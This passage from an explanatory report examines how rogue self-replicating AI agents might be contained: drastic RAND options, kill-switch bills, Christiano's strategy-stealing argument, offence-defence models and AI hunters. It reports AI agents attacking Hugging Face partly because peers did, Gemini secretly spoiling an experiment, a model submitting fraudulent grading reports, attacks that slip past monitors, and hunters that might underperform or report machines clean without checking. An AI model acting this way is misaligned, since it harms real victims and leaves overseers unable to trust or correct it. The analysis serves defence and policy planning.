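Governments might consider much more drastic measures if all of this failed. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three: shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and using other AI tools against the rogue one. Vermeer chose them because the United States might be able to carry them out alone, quickly and worldwide. The study assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance and is about to cause a catastrophe.

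#### Shutting down the internet

No single switch can turn off the internet, because its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. The first of three attacks Vermeer considers is to disrupt the system networks use to route traffic. This would require control of nearly all the largest network operators at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States.

Disabling the central servers of the internet's address book looks more feasible, since nine of the twelve organisations that run them are based in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. But many networks keep their own copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day. A capable AI system could also probably manage without the address book, which exists mainly for people's convenience.

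The third way is to disconnect the internet's physical links. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The remaining traffic could take other routes, including satellites and private cables, so Vermeer expects that even a much larger effort would slow traffic but not stop it.

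Shutting down the internet would do enormous damage, because banks, emergency services, factories, traffic control and armed forces all depend on it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. Existing copies would keep running where they were, and people would have to find them without using the internet to coordinate. In the growth condition, a shutdown lengthens the doubling time but may also lower the removal rate.

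#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the atmosphere produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each pulse would be strong enough to do this over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack might harm the people fighting the AI system more than the system itself. It would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and that authorities who know which data centres to target would do better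 to cut the power to them.

Vermeer thought AI tools more promising than either of these but highly speculative. The study concludes that no existing technical tool is likely to be reliable against an AI system that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. This conclusion does not extend to every rogue agent, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures and anything that needs lengthy negotiation with other countries, which are the measures most likely to work against a population of agents with modest capabilities that need to pay for their servers.

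### Rules and plans by late 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline, because the government thought their safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, points out that the department was using a trade rule that wasn't designed for AI emergencies, and that it had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

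Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 to fill that gap, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to suspend individual accounts, stop a model from running or shut it down entirely. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things. The company would have to comply even while appealing, and defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

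The bill covers companies that offer a model as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It would therefore help against agents that run on hosted models but would be nearly useless against others. The definition excludes companies that publish a model's weights without hosting it and companies that only rent out machines. The secretary could widen the definition, but that would not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

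The bill also has a loophole because it does not count anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as an incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July, so OpenAI could argue that the secretary had no power to intervene, even though the victim was real.

The bill was one of several before Congress in early August. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) lists another, by Moran, that would require developers to report dangerous abilities and safety incidents within seven days. An executive order in June had directed federal agencies to devise a review process for the most advanced models before release. A White House official said the agencies had met the August 1 deadline, but the government had not published the result. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on AI oversight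 and transparency.

Another proposal, agent identification, would give each agent a credential naming the person or company responsible for it. Websites, banks and cloud companies could then refuse to deal with agents that had none. Some businesses already control their own agents in a similar way. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single agent or all of a company's agents by blocking the credentials they need.

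Identifying agents by credential works well inside a company, which knows what agents it has. On the open internet, a rogue agent without a credential could pretend to be a person, and a website could rule that out only by making its human visitors prove who they are. Identification would probably help most when a careless operator has lost track of an agent and somebody needs to know whom to call.

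Research institutes have started planning for emergencies. RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A working plan would have to settle in advance who may order a cloud company in another country to wipe a machine, and who pays if the order is a mistake.

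The police operation against Kimwolf and the other botnets is probably the best existing model for such a plan, but it came almost five months after XLab started tracking Kimwolf. A population of agents that doubled every four days would grow from one copy to a million in 80 days.

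## Could well-behaved AI contain rogue agents?

A population of copies that doubles every few days can grow faster than institutions can respond, since institutions take months to organise. Defenders with AI systems could work as fast as the copies and would probably have far more computing power. That might be enough to contain the copies if the defenders' systems are reliable and the law allows the necessary actions.

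### What defenders have more of

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was optimistic in a February 2024 interview, which Perrigo discusses in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*. Asked what would happen if somebody gave an AI the goal of dominating people, LeCun answered, "it's my good AI against your bad AI." He expected smarter, well-behaved systems to take down the bad ones, as police and armies do with bad people.

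An older post by LeCun, which Muehlhauser reproduces, points to one reason why well-behaved AI might win. Machines can be far better than people at a single narrow task. For example, a $30 toy can beat most people at chess. By the same reasoning, an AI built only to find rogue agents might outdo a more general system that has to earn money, hide and plan.

Model providers could have far more computing power than rogue agents. The million hijacked TV boxes described earlier would produce at most about 0.02 percent of the tokens that providers handle each day, so the providers have at least 5,000 times as much capacity. If they devoted 1 percent of it to defence, they would still have 50 times as much as the botnet.

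Defenders can also buy resources that a rogue agent has to earn or steal. They can sign contracts, call the police and ask a cloud company to search its machines. If the agents run on an open-weight model, defenders can download that model, run it in a closed laboratory and learn what traces it leaves. The agents could study the defenders in this way only if the defenders used open-weight models too.

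As an example of AI that already works as a defence, LeCun gave TIME Facebook's automatic detection of hate speech, which he said had risen from about 25 percent to 95 percent within a few years. The figure may be a share of the hate speech that Facebook removed, in which case it leaves out posts that nobody noticed. A count of removed rogue agents would also leave out the undetected ones. Facebook also owns the site it polices, whereas rogue agents could be on computers belonging to thousands of different people.

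Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, but nobody would have one if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly. But a self-replicating agent could make many copies of itself overnight, which an armed criminal cannot do with a gun. The comparison with the police also sets a modest standard, since police forces keep crime at a level most societies can tolerate but have never ended it.

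### The strategy-stealing assumption

In 2019, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a more careful argument, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption after a proof about certain board games. In a game such as noughts and crosses, an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any opening move, follow that method from there, and also always win. Both players cannot win, so the second player has no such method.

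Christiano's assumption is that whatever plan a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources could use a similar plan to gain about as much. Influence here means money, computing power and other things that are useful for almost any purpose. If the assumption holds, a well-behaved majority keeps its position, for the following reasons:

1. Suppose misaligned AI systems control 1 percent of the world's resources. People control the other 99 percent and have the help of AI systems that are just as capable.
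2. The misaligned systems work out the best plan for increasing their share.
3. The plan would work for anybody, because the resources it gathers are useful for almost any goal. The people's AI systems can find the same plan and carry it out on their behalf.
4. If every 1 percent of resources does equally well under that plan, each can expect to end up with an equal share. The shares have to add up to 100 percent, so the misaligned systems can expect to finish with the 1 percent they started with.

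The argument puts instrumental convergence to a reassuring use. If computing power helps with almost any goal, it also helps with good ones.

The argument implies that rogue agents' share of the world's resources would stay small, but that is weaker than containment. A population that permanently held 1 percent of those resources would be a gigantic criminal enterprise. Defenders would have to use their larger share to shrink that population, and the argument does not show that they could.

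#### Where the assumption fails

Christiano did not think that the assumption always holds, and he listed ways in which it could fail. Several matter for rogue agents:

- Developers may find it easier to build AI that pursues goals with an easily checked result. Training an agent to increase a bank balance is simpler than training it to look after people's interests.
- People need food, air and a working society. An attack that left every computer running could still ruin them.
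- Agents may persuade people to give up their aims or their resources.
- An agent that does not care about destruction can threaten people who do.
- Agents with one simple goal can coordinate more easily than companies and governments with many conflicting ones.
- People may not try to keep their influence. Some care little about the distant future, and some may hand resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

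Threats are a problem for this reasoning, which assumes that one side's loss is the other's gain. Suppose rogue agents demand that a company leave ten of its servers alone, which would cost it $1 million. If it refuses, they will attack a power grid, with a 5 percent chance of doing $100 million of damage. Refusing has an expected cost of $5 million, so giving in looks cheaper, at least until other agents learn that the threat worked and make their own. The company cannot make the same threat in return, because the agents have no power grid for it to attack.

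Rogue agents can also use plans that well-behaved AI must not copy, such as breaking into strangers' computers. Even a small growth advantage from this would compound. If the agents' resources grew by 5 percent a month and everybody else's by 3 percent, a 1 percent share would become about 9 percent in ten years. But lawful owners can borrow, enforce contracts and invest openly, so they may well grow faster than agents that have to hide.

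Critics of the assumption also objected that an AI that defers to its user may defer to the user's mistakes, while a misaligned AI is free to ignore them. Christiano replied that people need not design the plans themselves. They could ask an AI to protect their resources and keep them in control, and use other AI systems to help them judge its proposals. His argument therefore depends heavily on how reliable those systems are.

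### Whether attack or defence gains more from AI

In Christiano's argument, a unit of resources is equally useful to everyone. In a conflict it may not be, because some attacks take far fewer resources than the defences against them. The offence-defence balance describes whether a given amount of resources achieves more for the attacker or the defender. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that this balance can change as both sides invest more, even if neither gets ahead.

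Their simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is of little use because attackers can go around it. Doubling the spending to close the gap provides far more than twice the protection.

They apply the same idea to unknown software flaws. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*, as long as neither side has found them all. The table shows this number for a system with 100 flaws.

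| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender finds as many | Usable flaws if the defender finds three times as many, up to all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 20 | 16 | 8 |
| 30 | 21 | 3 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 |

When attacker and defender are both weak, they tend to find different flaws, so better tools for both help the attacker. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, further improvement on both sides leaves the attacker with fewer flaws to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where attackers first exploit gaps in a defensive line and then run out of them as the line fills up.

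This suggests that AI could make computers less safe for a while before making them safer. OpenAI expected the opposite when it wrote that defenders can briefly have the advantage. Both views can be right if defenders get the best models first. In the table, a defender who finds three times as many flaws as the attacker keeps the number of flaws the attacker can use below nine throughout.

Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for rogue agents. It assumes that programmers add no new flaws, but in practice defenders have to find old flaws faster than new software introduces others. It also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it, but if a computer's owner never installs updates, an attacker who has found 90 flaws can use all 90. Better flaw-finding might therefore help only the attacker on neglected TV boxes and routers.

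Garfinkel and Dafoe also describe missile defence as a contest in which greater investment probably never comes to favour the defender. An attacker launches *A* missiles, and the defender spreads *D* interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability *P*, and each surviving missile hits with probability *Q*. The expected number of hits is then *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*). If both *A* and *D* double, so does the expected number of hits.

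Fraud by message may be more like missile defence than like a search for flaws. A filter that stops 99 percent of scam messages lets through 10 out of 1,000 and 10,000 out of a million, so the harm can grow a thousandfold even if the filter works equally well. To keep the harm constant, defenders would have to reduce the share of messages that gets through as fast as agents increased the number sent.

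One response is to favour technology that protects people even if nobody catches the attacker. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for speeding up defensive technology, including more secure software. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper about trying to protect critical infrastructure even against a superintelligent attacker. Such protection would work equally well against a rogue agent and a criminal with an obedient one. It would also remain useful after somebody had released a dangerous model's weights. But hardening every important system would take years, and it would not remove copies already running on less important ones.

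### AI built to hunt other AI

Removing those copies would require more active measures. Besides the nuclear pulse and the internet shutdown, Vermeer considered two kinds of AI tool that defenders could release against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide.

Defenders could release "digital vermin", programs that spread from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. The idea comes from Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist and treats the world's computers as an ecosystem and the vermin as an introduced pest. The vermin would have to modify themselves to survive on different machines and to withstand the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. A built-in kill switch would be desirable, but Vermeer calls it optional because the rogue AI might find and use it.

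This would be a drastic remedy for agents that commit fraud on rented servers. Such agents need only a small part of a machine's time, while the owner needs the rest, so the vermin would probably harm the owner more than the agents had. The vermin would also be self-replicating programs that evolve to resist removal, which is what the defenders were trying to eliminate.

A "hunter/killer AI" would enter infected systems, find the rogue AI and delete it. It would need to be skilled at breaking into computers, able to defeat an opponent that adapts, and reliably under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements are incompatible. The hunter may lose if it has to wait for permission and its opponent does not, but giving it the same freedom may let it escape control in the same way and become what Vermeer warns could be "a secondary problem".

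The hunter's main advantage would be computing power. A rogue AI has to gather resources from scattered, defended machines, while a hunter could have whole data centres to itself. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control, if ability in such a contest depends on computing power. That is uncertain, because more computing power helps a hunter analyse a suspicious program but doesn't help it work out which of a billion devices to examine.

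Defenders would not need all of this against less capable agents. A hunter that works only on machines with their owners' permission does not have to break in or make unauthorized copies of itself. Antivirus software works this way. The danger Vermeer describes comes mostly from hunters that enter computers uninvited, which defenders would need mainly for machines whose owners are absent or unwilling to help.

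One precedent for a hunter AI is Welchia, a worm that an unknown programmer released in 2003. It entered Windows computers without permission to remove another worm, Blaster, and install Microsoft's fix. Although Welchia was meant to help, it produced so much traffic as it spread that it disrupted networks. It had no language model and could not change its plans, so it failed in a simpler way than a hunter AI might.

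### How reliable AI defenders have been

AI can already help with defence. OpenAI's Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and fixing each flaw leaves rogue agents one less way in. OpenAI's new monitoring might also have caught the Hugging Face attack early, although the company made that estimate after the event.

Changing software on many computers at once carries its own risk. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update meant to help detect attacks. The update was faulty and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew it within an hour and a half, but owners had to repair many of the machines by hand.

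Quick repairs can still be worthwhile even if one update goes wrong. But AI may find flaws faster than people can safely fix them, because somebody has to check that each fix does not break the system it protects. AI could help with that testing too, but then it would have to be reliable at both finding flaws and testing fixes.

#### Quiet underperformance

Defenders also need AI that tries its best and reports honestly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did neither when it secretly spoiled an experiment in Anthropic's simulated laboratory. The OpenAI model that tried to submit fraudulent reports while grading other models is even closer to defensive work, because defensive AI would mainly check on other AI systems.

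An AI defender might object to its task, as Gemini did, because defensive work can look like wrongdoing. Researchers need examples of evasion to catch agents that evade monitors, and an AI that hunts rogue agents has to delete other AI systems. A model with doubts about this might search half-heartedly and report that it found nothing. Its operators might then stop looking, whereas they could give the job to another model if it refused openly.

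Neither model was hunting rogue agents, and a model that objects to one experiment might still willingly remove a program that steals from people. Operators could test an AI hunter by planting harmless copies of a rogue agent on some machines and seeing whether the hunter reports them, though a hunter that recognised the test might search hard only during the test.

#### Faults that defenders share

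Defenders could guard against a bad hunter by having several systems check the same machine. This helps less if the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three systems misses 10 percent of rogue agents. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 1 agent in 1,000. But if half of each system's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5 percent of agents get past all of them, 50 times as many.

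Half of the simulated attacks in Anthropic's tests escaped monitoring every time, which suggests that blind spots are common. If a monitor had an independent 50 percent chance of catching an attack on each trial, only about one attack in 1,000 would escape ten trials in a row. The monitor must have been almost unable to detect some attacks, and running it again did not help.

Agents may also pick up bad behavior from one another. Nearly all the agents that had spent hours on OpenAI's improvised message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, and one said it did so partly because its peers were doing it. Most of them ran on the same research model and were stuck on similar exercises, so some might have misbehaved without the others' example.

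Those agents were trying to pass a test, not defending anything. But operators would probably judge a team of hunters by how many machines it had checked, and a hunter could raise its score by reporting machines as clean without checking them. If other hunters saw the report accepted, they might do the same. Defenders could reduce this risk by keeping hunters from reading each other's work, but the team would then lose the benefit of shared discoveries.

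Using models from different developers should help too, but probably less than expected, because models from different companies can have the same faults. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic improvised similar kinds of cooperation. The worst arrangement would be for an agent and its guard to run on the same model. METR came close to this when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts of an attack in which GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part.

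However, similarity between attackers' and defenders' models helps defenders when they search for software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders gain if both sides tend to discover the same flaws, because attackers then find fewer that defenders have missed. Defenders might therefore search for flaws with the models attackers are most likely to use, and monitor with models as different from those as possible.

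### A lead in capability

LeCun expected the good AI to be the smarter one. Yoshua Bengio agrees that AI could help defend against rogue systems but doubts that defenders can count on a lead. In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would not trust this defence alone to be a "silver bullet". He worried most that somebody would discover a better training method and suddenly produce an AI far more capable than any other. A large and varied group of safe AI systems could help against a rogue AI of similar intelligence, but perhaps not against one far more intelligent than all of them.

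Bengio also gives a formula that shows how much the risk of catastrophe depends on defence. The risk is roughly *A* × (1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*), where *A* is the chance that within ten years a medium-sized company could afford to build superhuman AI. If one could, *B* is the chance that somebody tells such an AI to do something catastrophic, and *C* is the chance that somebody makes one that is autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is the chance that existing defences protect us if either happens.

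If many people have access to such AI, the middle term will be close to 1, because only one of them has to be malicious or careless. With *A* at 50 percent, the risk is then about 25 percent if defences have an even chance of working and 5 percent if they have a 90 percent chance. Better defences can therefore reduce the risk even if nobody prevents the first release. But the formula refers to existing defences, and Bengio notes that these are designed to stop single, carefully written programs, not many different ones that AI launches at once.

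The agents most likely to replicate in the near future would not be superhuman and would probably run on open-weight models. AI companies could use stronger models against them as long as the companies stayed ahead. But defenders would have to use that lead before it ran out. If open-weight models caught up in six months, and defenders took a year to fix a flaw they found today, attackers could exploit it for the last six months of that year. Defenders would have no lead over an agent running on weights stolen from a leading company.

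A lead also helps defenders only if the stronger AI works for them. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio wrote that nobody knew how to make an AI at least as capable as people reliably behave as its developers intended. That remains a serious objection to building a very capable AI with broad freedom to hunt rogue agents. It is a less serious objection to weaker tools with a narrow job, such as scanning one company's servers for unauthorised copies.

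LeCun and Bengio draw opposite conclusions about who should have powerful AI. Meta released its models openly while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, and if good AI is the best protection, there is a case for giving it to as many people as possible. Bengio would limit access to superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe, and have international organisations develop safe ones that could help fight rogue AI. Open release gives defenders more tools, but it also gives rogue agents models that no company can switch off. Open release helps containment only if defenders use the models better than attackers do.

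### Authority to act

Even a fast and trustworthy AI defender would need permission to act. Smith and colleagues found that participants in the RAND exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. A defender might trace an attack to a foreign data centre within minutes and then wait days while governments worked out whether another state was behind it, and the rogue agents could keep acting during that time.

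Some delay is worthwhile because automatic removal would affect many innocent people. Suppose an AI defender examines 10 million rented machines, 1,000 of which are running rogue agents. If it finds every rogue agent but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other machines, about 10,000 of the roughly 11,000 machines it flags will belong to ordinary customers. Some of those might be running a hospital's records or a payment system.

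People could check the flagged machines first. At ten minutes each, the 11,000 cases would take about 1,800 hours, or a little over two working days for 100 staff. That is slower than an automated check but fast enough to help against copies that double every four days. Defenders could also pause a suspicious machine without deleting anything, so a customer whose machine was paused by mistake would lose a few hours of work but no data.

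A cloud company's contracts can give it permission in advance to suspend customers' machines. AI defenders would therefore have the clearest authority in data centres, where the machines are also the most powerful and the easiest to inspect. They would have the least authority over millions of household devices in dozens of countries, whose owners have not agreed to any intervention and may not know that anything is wrong.
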